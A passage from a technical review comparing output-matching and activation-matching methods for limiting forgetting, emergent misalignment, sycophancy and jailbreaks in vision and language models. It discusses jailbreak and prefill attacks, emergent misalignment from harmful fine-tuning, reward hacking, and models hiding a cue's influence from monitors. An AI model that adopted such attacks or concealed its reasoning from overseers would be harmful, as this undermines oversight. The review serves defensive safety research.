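The table gives results for seven of the ten tasks and the average over all ten. In each pair, the first number is the probe's accuracy on the new task and the second is the average $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ on the other datasets. All three methods start from a classifier already fitted to the new task with the encoder frozen, because starting this way led to less forgetting.

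| New task | Fine-tuning | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 85.0 / −0.6 | 83.9 / +0.5 | 85.3 / −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.4 / −0.1 | 86.9 / +1.0 | 89.0 / +0.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.9 / −3.8 | 98.2 / −0.9 | 98.2 / +1.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5 / −0.9 | 95.0 / +1.2 | 97.8 / +1.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7 / −6.0 | 99.2 / +1.5 | 99.5 / +2.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5 / −8.7 | 96.5 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −0.3 |
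| ImageNet | 82.1 / −0.9 | 80.8 / −0.1 | 82.2 / +0.4 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 91.6 / −2.6 | 90.7 / +0.3 | 91.7 / +0.9 |

L2SP prevents most of the forgetting but lowers accuracy on the new task by about a point. LDIFS prevents slightly more forgetting and does not lower new-task accuracy on average. L2SP loses the most accuracy on the traffic signs, which don't look much like ordinary photographs. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports a similar result in older networks, where L2SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets unlike ImageNet.

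Models trained with LDIFS and L2SP differ by only 0.6 points on average in how much they retain, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs for these scores. The difference from ordinary fine-tuning is much larger, and it appears in zero-shot accuracy too. After training on EuroSAT, average zero-shot accuracy on the other eight datasets rose by 2.1 points with LDIFS and fell by 0.8 with L2SP. Probe and zero-shot accuracy can still diverge on a single dataset. Training on CIFAR-100 with LDIFS lowered probe accuracy on RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, by only 0.4 points but zero-shot accuracy by 6.9, so the features still contained the information but the model used it less well.

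When Mukhoti and colleagues matched only the last layer, the encoder forgot considerably more, and the distance over all five points hardly shrank. PODNet also gained most from matching intermediate layers.

A further experiment compared LDIFS with earlier continual-learning methods by fine-tuning CLIP on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial scenes, and testing it on six datasets outside the sequence. Probe accuracy on those six fell by 4.2 points with no penalty, by 4.2 with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which matches outputs, and by 3.8 with less-forgetting learning, which matches the last feature layer. With LDIFS, which matches several layers, it rose by 0.1. All three methods did their matching on the new training images, but only LDIFS prevented a drop in accuracy outside the sequence.

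Retraining on the data of every task so far kept accuracy on the house numbers within 0.02 points of its peak, while LDIFS lost 0.4 points. But retraining lost 4.7 points on the six outside datasets. A developer who protects a model by mixing in old examples should probably expect the same imbalance, with good protection for what the examples cover and little for the rest.

LDIFS caused the least forgetting in all nine pretrained encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet. The encoders were of four kinds, and some had been pretrained on images alone. Larger encoders forgot less than smaller ones under every method.

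### Why new images were enough

LDIFS measures drift only on images from the new task. Less-forgetting learning has the same restriction, which looked like a serious weakness when Li and Hoiem trained an ImageNet classifier on digits. To check whether it matters for LDIFS, Mukhoti and colleagues also measured feature distance on other datasets. When they computed the penalty on satellite images alone, the features of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images also stayed close to their original values. They conclude that the fine-tuning data can be sufficient for computing the penalty.

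One likely reason is that a network's lower layers process all images in similar ways, so preserving their features on satellite photographs mostly preserves them on photographs of cats too. Another is that CLIP starts with far more general features than a classifier trained only on ImageNet. Neither reason guarantees that matching features on unrelated data will preserve a behavior that depends on particular content, such as refusing a dangerous request.

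Later work on image-text models has questioned LDIFS's choice of data and distance. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) computes its feature penalty on generic images unrelated to the new task, and only at the last layer, because using more layers would have required too many computing resources at its scale. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) argues that L2 distance may not show whether two models encode the same concepts. It instead aligns the structure of the two feature distributions, and reports less forgetting than other fine-tuning methods on ten tasks.

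### The test against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues took the perspective of a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an API and wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping them from teaching the model new things. They compared KL and LDIFS with three other kinds of defense: steering with persona vectors, inoculation prompting and mixing in safe examples. Mixing in carefully selected safe examples worked best overall.

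The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32B version, open models from Alibaba. Each run trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for one pass over 5,400 examples from one of four datasets. One dataset contains code with hidden security flaws, and the other three contain subtly harmful answers to innocent questions about law, medicine and security. Both penalties used these same training examples. LDIFS penalized the squared distance between the trained model's residual-stream vectors and the original model's, joined across every fifth layer and all token positions.

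After training, they asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also tested each model on 30 held-out questions from its training subject, to see how well it had learned the narrow misbehavior. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model.

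| Training data | General: no defense | General: KL | General: LDIFS | Own subject: no defense | Own subject: KL | Own subject: LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |

KL removed at least 90% of the emergent misalignment on every dataset, while LDIFS removed essentially none. This reverses the result with CLIP, where matching outputs on the new data barely helped and matching several layers worked very well.

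With KL, incoherent answers also fell from 11–23% to 0.5–2.3%, so KL's success was not an artifact of excluding them from the count. Training on harmless answers to the same kinds of questions produced misalignment rates of at most 1.34%, compared with 0.08% for the original model, so the subject matter alone does not explain the broad damage.

In the 32B model, KL reduced misaligned answers from 40.83% to 5.83% on the legal data, from 35.42% to 2.50% on the medical data, and from 40.83% to 2.92% on the security data. The study reports no LDIFS results for this model, so the evidence against LDIFS comes from a single 7B model.

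The percentages also depend on the judge. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with GPT-4o, the absolute figures changed but the ranking of the methods did not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which rescoring the same answers with another judge or threshold changed the rates substantially. A different judge could easily turn 25% into 20%, but seems unlikely to close the gap between KL and LDIFS.

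### Arithmetic with swapped operators

KL's protection had a drawback, which a synthetic dataset called OpSwap revealed. The model has to simplify arithmetic expressions, and the harder tiers change what the operators mean. In tier 1, plus and times swap meanings, so $4 + 2$ equals 8. The task is harmless, but learning it requires giving answers to which the original model would assign very low probability.

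| Correct answers (%) | Original model | Fine-tuning, no penalty | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 (normal operators) | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 | 36.00 |
| Tier 1 | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 29.40 |
| Tier 2 | 1.00 | 34.30 | 1.00 | 34.90 |
| Tier 3 | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 | 37.69 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing on the swapped tiers, where its scores exactly match the original model's. With LDIFS, it learned about as well as with no penalty.

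KL does not block every kind of new learning. On questions in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.60%, KL 44.55% and LDIFS 39.45%. The answers are phrases from a given passage, and the original model may already have given such phrases a fair probability even though it never produced an exact match. On OpSwap, by contrast, the original model strongly favors the ordinary answer to $4 + 2$.

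LDIFS left narrow misbehavior, broad misbehavior and coherence almost unchanged, so it may look like the gentler method on OpSwap only because its penalty was too weak to affect anything.

### Too weak, or wrong in principle?

Kaczér and colleagues tested both penalties at five strengths. Averaging their scores over the four datasets gives the following percentages of misaligned answers.

| $\lambda$ | KL: general | KL: own subject | LDIFS: general | LDIFS: own subject |
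|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 19.5 | 36.0 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 19.1 | 36.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 18.6 | 36.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 36.0 |

KL shows the usual trade-off, with both kinds of misbehavior disappearing as the penalty grows. LDIFS shows no trend in either across a hundredfold range of penalty strengths, so Kaczér and colleagues reported it at the largest value they had tried, 1.0.

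Every score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the KL penalty on the legal data scores 2.21% in the main results and 2.96% in the sweep, at the same setting. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which also tested KL penalties on a Qwen model trained on malicious responses, reports standard deviations of 1 to 5 points for misalignment rates between 4% and 26%. Noise of that size could hide a small benefit from LDIFS, but not one as large as the KL penalty's.

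The LDIFS penalty probably never constrained the model much, because the narrow behavior was no harder to learn with it. Holding the hidden states still on the training data should have made that behavior harder to learn. If LDIFS had failed in principle, we would expect misalignment to spread even with the hidden states held still. The study does not report how far they moved, which would have settled whether the penalty was too weak.

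The scale of the penalty is a likely cause. Mukhoti and colleagues normalize the features at each point, while the formula in Kaczér and colleagues' paper uses raw residual-stream vectors. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of the 3,584 numbers in one of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states by 0.1. The squared distance is then about 36 for one token at one layer, and about 18,000 over 100 tokens and five layers. Even $\lambda = 0.01$ would add about 180 to a task loss that is usually around 1. A penalty that large would be hard to miss, so the code probably averages or normalizes the distance in some way that the formula omits.

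If it averages over all the numbers, the same drift gives a negligible penalty of 0.01 at $\lambda = 1$. With the normalization from the CLIP experiments, a sideways drift of 10% of each vector's length gives a penalty of about 0.05 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.5 at the $\lambda = 10$ that Mukhoti and colleagues used. On either reading, the sweep probably stopped before the penalty was strong enough to matter. The sweep spans a factor of 100, while the choice between summing and averaging changes the penalty by a factor of more than a million in this example.

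KL's coefficient is no easier to interpret. At a single token where the training answer is $y$, the loss $-\log p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p)$ is smallest when

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \lambda\, p_0(y)}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting in the main results, this gives $y$ a probability of at least 91%, even if the original model gave it zero probability. Reversing the order of the two distributions lowers the figure to about two thirds for a token that had a probability of one in a million under the original model. Neither figure explains a score of exactly zero on swapped addition. Training may have ended long before it reached this optimum, or the code may sum the KL over all the tokens of an answer but average the task loss, which would make the penalty's effective weight many times $\lambda$. Either way, the experiment may have compared a strong output penalty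 with a very weak hidden-state penalty.

There is some reason to expect a stronger version to work on the same training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on general evaluation questions. A penalty that prevented the shifts on training prompts should therefore prevent part of the shifts on evaluation questions, much as LDIFS on satellite images kept CLIP's features stable on other photographs. However, *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. Without one, matching hidden states would have no particular advantage over matching outputs.

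The CLIP result may also be a poor guide to emergent misalignment. Training on satellite images does not reward a model for failing to recognize digits, so CLIP's forgetting was a side effect. The harmful datasets do reward bad advice, and broad misalignment may be one of the easiest ways for a model to produce it. To be useful, LDIFS would have to let the hidden states change enough for the model to learn the bad advice while preventing broad misalignment, and squared distance does not distinguish between the two.

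KL at $\lambda = 0.03$ is a reasonable baseline for a fairer test. It left 96% of the narrow misbehavior in place and removed 43% of the broad misalignment. Testing whether LDIFS can do better would require raising its coefficient until the own-subject scores start to fall, then comparing the two penalties at equal scores.

### What happens when the KL penalty is removed

KL regularization's protection may not last beyond the training run that includes it. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that KL regularization suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty. A company that controls every fine-tuning run can keep the penalty on, but it loses that control once a customer has the weights.

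The same researchers argue that misalignment spreads because becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned only about, say, medicine, and because the general solution is more stable. A KL penalty can keep a model at the narrow solution, but once the penalty is gone, ordinary training tends to move the model toward the general one.

If this is right, L2SP would be a poor defense here despite its good results on CLIP, because it favors small weight changes, and the smallest change that fits the harmful data would make the model broadly misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues did not test a weight penalty, so this remains a prediction.

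The original aligned model also becomes misaligned when trained on harmful data without a penalty. A model trained with a KL penalty is therefore fragile only if it becomes misaligned sooner than the original does under that same training. If so, its disposition had already changed even though it still answered general questions well, because a model that had kept its old disposition should be about as hard to corrupt as before.

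Nobody appears to have run this test on a model trained with LDIFS, and at the strengths Kaczér and colleagues used, there would be no protection to lose. However, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that misalignment can re-emerge during prolonged training even while a penalty on changes in a few selected internal features is still active.

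## Activation consistency training compared with output training

LDIFS was probably too weak to constrain the model in the emergent-misalignment test, so its failure there is poor evidence against matching activations in general. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared matching activations with matching outputs more fairly. They trained models to ignore misleading parts of a prompt with each method, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

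### Ignoring a misleading cue

In one form of sycophancy, a model answers a question correctly when a user simply asks it, but may switch to a wrong answer because the user mentions preferring that one. A jailbreak is text placed around a harmful request that gets a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the model behaves well on a clean prompt $x_c$ and badly on a wrapped prompt $x_w$, which adds misleading text to the same request. Consistency training uses the model's own behavior on the clean prompt as the target for the wrapped one, so nobody has to write the correct responses.

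Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, does this with outputs. The initial model, with weights $\theta_0$, generates a response $y$ to the clean prompt, and the trainer fine-tunes the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_w), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_c).$$

The BCT loss, averaged over the initial model's possible responses, equals the KL divergence between the initial model's distribution on the clean prompt and the trained model's on the wrapped prompt, plus a constant. BCT is therefore a form of output matching that uses a sampled response in place of the full distribution.

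Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the residual stream instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\, \lVert h_{l,t}(x_w;\theta) - h_{l,t}(x_c;\theta_0) \rVert_2^2.$$

The average covers all layers and every token in the shared suffix, which is the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. If the user's opinion comes before the question, the suffix contains the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the suffix may shrink to the few formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching every position, but training became unstable.

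The penalties in earlier sections compare two models on the same text, so they start at zero. The ACT loss compares them on different texts, so it starts above zero, and the model must change to lower it. When $x_w = x_c$, the ACT loss becomes ordinary hidden-state matching. Both methods still use a frozen copy of the model as the reference, and the tests use prompts outside the training data, so the test results show how far the effects of each target spread.

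BCT trains on response tokens and ACT only on prompt tokens, so a difference between their results could come from the choice of tokens as well as from matching outputs or activations. One could separate the two effects by running the trained model and the frozen reference on the same clean response and matching their hidden states there too. Irpan and colleagues limited ACT to prompts so that it would not depend on stored responses, which can become outdated.

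### The patching test

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether clean activations were enough to remove sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. While the model processed each prompt, they replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt, a technique called activation patching. They stopped patching once the model began to respond.

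The unpatched model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%, and patching all layers raised it to 86%.

The 86% is about as high as the score could go. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the clean questions correctly. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it picks each one 13% of the time, so without seeing the suggestion it would avoid the suggested wrong option about 87% of the time. Patching every layer and position therefore had nearly the same effect as deleting the suggestion.

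When only one layer was patched, the response tokens could still attend to the original activations in the layers up to that one, and this was enough to preserve more than half of the suggestion's effect. This is another reason to match many layers, as PODNet and LDIFS do.

ACT matches activations only on the shared suffix. It doesn't constrain the activations on the suggestion itself, so the response can still depend on them even if the loss is zero. The fully patched model, which Irpan and colleagues use as a stand-in for a model with zero activation loss, therefore meets a stricter condition than ACT imposes. After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64.0% of the time, about as often as with one layer patched.

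### Results on sycophancy

For sycophancy, the test questions came from MMLU and the training questions from other multiple-choice datasets. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer. The last column gives the estimated score without any suggestion, calculated from each model's accuracy in the same way as the 87% above.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT | No suggestion (estimate) |
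|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 97 |

On the four Gemma models, ACT and BCT work about equally well, each removing between a third and a little over half of the suggestion's effect. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equivalently on sycophancy, but this does not hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model that they tested with its reasoning mode off. On that model, ACT barely changed sycophancy and lowered accuracy on clean questions from 90.3% to 87.8%, while BCT reduced sycophancy by 3.2 points and accuracy by 1.2 points.

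### Results on jailbreaks

The training data for jailbreaks contained only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Attack success was measured on jailbroken requests, some using kinds of jailbreak absent from training. The models were also tested on harmless requests that look harmful, to see how often they still answered. In each pair below, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the percentage of harmless requests answered, each averaged over two test sets.

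| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 19.4 / 81.6 | 9.5 / 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 19.1 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 57.8 / 94.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 47.5 / 97.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 38.1 / 88.3 | 5.7 / 75.5 |

BCT prevents more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. ACT removes most of the successful attacks on the Gemma 2 models with almost no downside, but it works much less well on the three newer models. The paper does not explain this difference.

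The two methods are harder to rank on Gemini because BCT also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Relative to the untrained model, ACT reduced attack success by 3.5 points for each point it reduced answers to harmless requests, and BCT by 2.8. Irpan and colleagues say that some BCT runs gave milder protection with less over-refusal, while none of their ACT runs on Gemini reduced attack success nearly as much as BCT did. The case for BCT is clearer on Gemma 3 27B, where it reduced attack success by 51 points and answers to harmless requests by about 4. The harmless test sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points on them are uncertain.

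After ACT, Gemini was more likely to explain its refusals, or to play along with a role-play while withholding the dangerous information. Its refusals after BCT were more uniform and direct, perhaps because BCT trains on particular words.

When Gemini was trained with both losses, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with BCT alone. This is weak evidence that training on activations adds no benefit, because the ACT term had a weight of only $10^{-4}$, and Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients overwhelmed it.

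### Similar behavior from different internal changes

BCT and ACT both reduce sycophancy on the Gemma models, but they seem to change the network in different ways. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with each method's loss and tracked the other's. During BCT, the distance between the wrapped and clean activations rose. During ACT, that distance fell as intended, but BCT's loss hardly decreased.

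The first result is a large-scale example of how output matching leaves room for a model's hidden states to change. The model learned to respond to a wrapped prompt more as it would to the clean one, even though its hidden states on the two prompts moved further apart. The better behavior therefore did not require greater similarity in the residual stream.

The second result may arise because BCT's loss covers every token of the response, while sycophancy depends mostly on which answer the model chooses. ACT could change that choice on many questions without making the particular wording of the rest of the clean response much more probable.

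### Matching attention and MLP activations

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two internal targets. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the activations inside each multilayer perceptron, just before its last matrix. With $g$ for this vector on the clean prompt and $\tilde g$ for the same token's vector on the wrapped one, the loss is the average over tokens and layers of

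$$1 - \frac{\tilde g^\top g}{\lVert \tilde g \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}.$$

Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights. With $a$ for the weights that one head gives at one token on the clean prompt and $\tilde a$ for those on the wrapped one, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(a \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde a \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + \tilde a),$$

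which stays finite even where one distribution gives a position no weight. Both methods train LoRA adapters on the attention matrices and compute the reference by switching the adapter off.

Their tests of MLPCT's settings suggest that the same loss can succeed or fail depending on its scale, as may also be the case with LDIFS. On Gemma 3 4B, a suggestion initially made the model 53 percentage points more likely to pick the suggested answer. Training with cosine distance cut this to 7 points, but normalizing the vectors and then taking the squared error cut it only to 36. Gautam and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the loss of information about magnitude, but cosine distance ignores magnitude too. If the code normalized each token's vector, as the description suggests, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, as with LUCIR's penalty. Averaging the squared error over thousands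 of features would then make it much smaller than the cosine distance.

The next table gives the main results. The bias ratio is the suggestion's effect after training divided by its effect before, so 0 means training removed the effect and 1 means training left it unchanged. The agreement score is the share of opinion questions on which the model agrees with the user, where 0.50 means no sycophancy. The prefill score is the rise in compliance when an attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. The sycophancy and jailbreak figures are averages over five models, and the prefill figures are averages over two.

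| Target | Bias ratio, held-out | Bias ratio, MMLU | Agreement with user | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Outputs (BCT) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – | 0.65 |
| MLP activations (MLPCT) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.37 | – |
| Attention weights (AttCT) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

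Training on internal targets removes much more of the effect of a suggested answer than output training does, but it has no such advantage on opinion questions. BCT's average on those questions depends on one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.46. On the other four models, BCT changed agreement little and ACT did better.

Two cells are empty because the paper's figures for them are unreliable. Its summary lists jailbreak results for ACT that are identical to BCT's on all three test sets, but according to the detailed results, ACT was not tested on jailbreaks. The summary also lists a perfect prefill score for MLPCT, but that score came from MLPCT and BCT together. AttCT's jailbreak average combines uneven results. AttCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.24 on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 0.06 to 0.27 on Qwen3-4B, which already refused almost everything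 before the training.

### Why a prefill leaves nothing to match

The internal targets fail on prefill attacks because each token in the transformer can draw only on earlier tokens, and the attacker's text comes after the whole prompt. The prompt's activations are therefore the same with and without that text. Before training, the adapter has no effect, so the wrapped and clean activations on the shared prompt are identical. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, which leaves no training signal. BCT's loss applies to the tokens of the reply, which the attacker's text does affect, and BCT reduced the prefill score to zero on both models.

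ACT still changed the models. It raised the prefill score on Gemma 3 27B from 36% to 80% and lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.4% to 50.6%. An exactly zero gradient could not have caused these changes. Common optimizers rescale gradients, which can turn tiny rounding errors into full-sized steps, and that may have happened here. Whatever the cause, the damage is not a fair measure of activation matching.

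This degenerate case is also the closest to anchoring. Once another loss starts to move the weights, matching activations on the shared prompt acts as an ordinary drift penalty, because it compares the trained model with the frozen one on identical text. Gautam and colleagues use MLPCT this way in a run that combines it with BCT and a KL penalty. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combination was as effective against prefills as BCT alone, and its MMLU accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 58.6% for BCT alone. This small difference could come from the KL penalty.

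### Repeated rejection and borrowed personas

Some models produce increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 20 turns of neutral rejection. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high distress. In a separate test, the model could issue a command to delete itself. The table includes a control trained on ordinary instructions.

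| Measure | No training | Instructions only | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High distress at turn 20, everyday requests (%) | 62.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| High distress at turn 20, puzzles (%) | 89.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| Average frustration, puzzles | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |
| Self-deletion, everyday requests (%) | 42 | 18 | 2 | 45 | 37 | 32 |
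| Self-deletion, puzzles (%) | 47 | 9 | 0 | 39 | 43 | 36 |

BCT almost eliminates the behavior, while the internal targets make frustration worse overall. The internal targets produce a lower rate of self-deletion than the untrained model in five of the six cases, although Gautam and colleagues say the rate matches or exceeds the untrained model's. Part of the increase in distress on everyday requests may come from fine-tuning in general, since the instruction-only control also got worse on those requests.

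Their explanation is that the clean and wrapped texts no longer correspond. The clean prompt is a single question, while the wrapped one is a long conversation. The loss covers a stretch of that conversation with a median length of 612 tokens, including an earlier reply and its rejection, which the clean prompt lacks. Many internal states can satisfy such a loss without producing a calm reply. BCT trains directly on calm replies, some of which another model had edited for tone, so it also provides more information about the desired behavior. An anchoring penalty would not have the correspondence problem.

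The paper contradicts itself on how frustration training affects responses to harmful requests. The main text reports that BCT raised jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.87, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would make the change a large improvement. The internal targets lowered the rate from 0.49 to between 0.34 and 0.39, so they made the model safer if the main text is right and less likely to refuse if the appendix is right. This experiment can't be used as evidence about refusal until the contradiction is resolved.

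Results on persona adoption also favor BCT. A list of individually harmless facts about a person can lead a model to answer as that person. Given 32 facts about a harmful figure, the model without consistency training did so 93% of the time. Gautam and colleagues trained the model on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 personas. BCT and MLPCT reduced the rate to zero, while ACT left it at 39% and AttCT at 49%. Unlike BCT, MLPCT also lowered the average score for ethical answers under benign personas from 90 to 60 out of 100.

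BCT can also have unwanted effects on other behavior, though. After the frustration training, the model gave much worse ethical answers when facts about a harmful persona followed the question. Its average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, but stayed between 76.4 and 80.8 with the internal targets. Gautam and colleagues suggest that BCT had taught the model to cooperate under pressure, which is harmful when the pressure is to play a tyrant.

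They also used BCT on models with emergent misalignment that appeared only under a particular system prompt. With that prompt restored, 28.9% to 40.4% of answers were misaligned, and BCT reduced this to nearly zero. They did not try an internal target on this problem.

### The conflict over sycophancy

The two studies' results for BCT and ACT on sycophancy differ sharply. By the estimates above, both methods left a little over half of the suggestion's effect on Gemma 3 4B and 27B in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, ACT left essentially none of the effect on either model, while BCT left all of it on the 4B model and 92% on the 27B.

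Weak training is a likely reason for BCT's poor results. Gautam and colleagues tested MLPCT and AttCT at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and may have used the same rate for BCT in the sycophancy runs. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained BCT with adapters of the same rank at rates 33 to 167 times as high, and found a significant reduction in sycophancy on Llama 3.1 8B, where Gautam and colleagues found almost none. BCT worked very well in the persona experiment, where Gautam and colleagues trained for three passes at a peak rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

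The jailbreak results fit this explanation. In the 2025 study, BCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but in the 2026 study attack success was still about 50% after BCT. The studies used different training data and attacks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but given the large effect in 2025, the 2026 study probably used too little BCT training.

This does not explain why ACT did so much better in 2026. The suggestions seem to have differed, since they raised Gemma 3 4B's rate of choosing the suggested answer by 52 points in 2026 but only about 27 in 2025. Irpan and colleagues also selected their runs partly for accuracy on clean questions, which may have favored milder training. ACT may need fewer or smaller updates than BCT to remove the effect of this kind of cue. That would be useful, but it would not show that activations remain the better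 target when both methods have enough training.

The same uncertainty affects Gautam and colleagues' study of the mechanism. On Gemma 3 4B, they measured the average change each method made to the activations. The changes from the three internal targets pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.75 in the attention outputs of a middle layer. BCT's change was unrelated to these, but BCT had not reduced sycophancy on this model, so its direction may reflect a failed training run. The similarity among the internal targets is better supported. Copying one late-layer activation from the ACT model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions that only the trained models answered correctly.

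In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The methods generally suppressed reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to test) and emergent misalignment, but amplified sycophancy. A flawed reference can pass on its flaws whether training matches activations or outputs. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only prompts whose clean versions the initial model had refused.

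### Matching how often a behavior occurs

Both BCT and ACT may constrain more than the developer intends. Imran and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce a clean response, or clean activations, also learns not to mention the cue. The model might still follow the user's suggestion but no longer mention it in its written reasoning, which would make the influence harder for a monitor to detect.

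Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), constrains only how often a chosen behavior occurs. The trainer samples 128 responses to the wrapped prompt and 128 to the clean one. Let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_w$ and $p_c$ be the average of $T$ on each prompt. Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

$$r_i = -(p_w - p_c)(T_i - p_w).$$

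If the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the suggestion and 5% without it, a response that follows the suggestion receives a reward of −0.21 and any other response receives 0.14. Reinforcement learning on this reward lowers the 40% rate toward 5%. The reward does not depend on whether the response mentions the suggestion.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B to resist one kind of misleading cue, then tested them on five others. BCT reduced bias more than RMCT on the trained cue. On the other five, the methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT reduced the average bias on GPT OSS. BCT made both models much less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer. RMCT largely avoided this, although it made GPT OSS mention the trained cue less often. RMCT used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but needed 16,384 sampled responses to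 train on them.

ACT was not tested, so its effect on a model's admissions that a cue influenced its answer is unknown. Matching all the activations on the prompt would remove both the cue's influence and any reason to mention it. In practice, ACT does not match them all, and it might weaken the influence and the reason to mention the cue by different amounts. ACT does not constrain the activations on the cue, so the model could still mention it.

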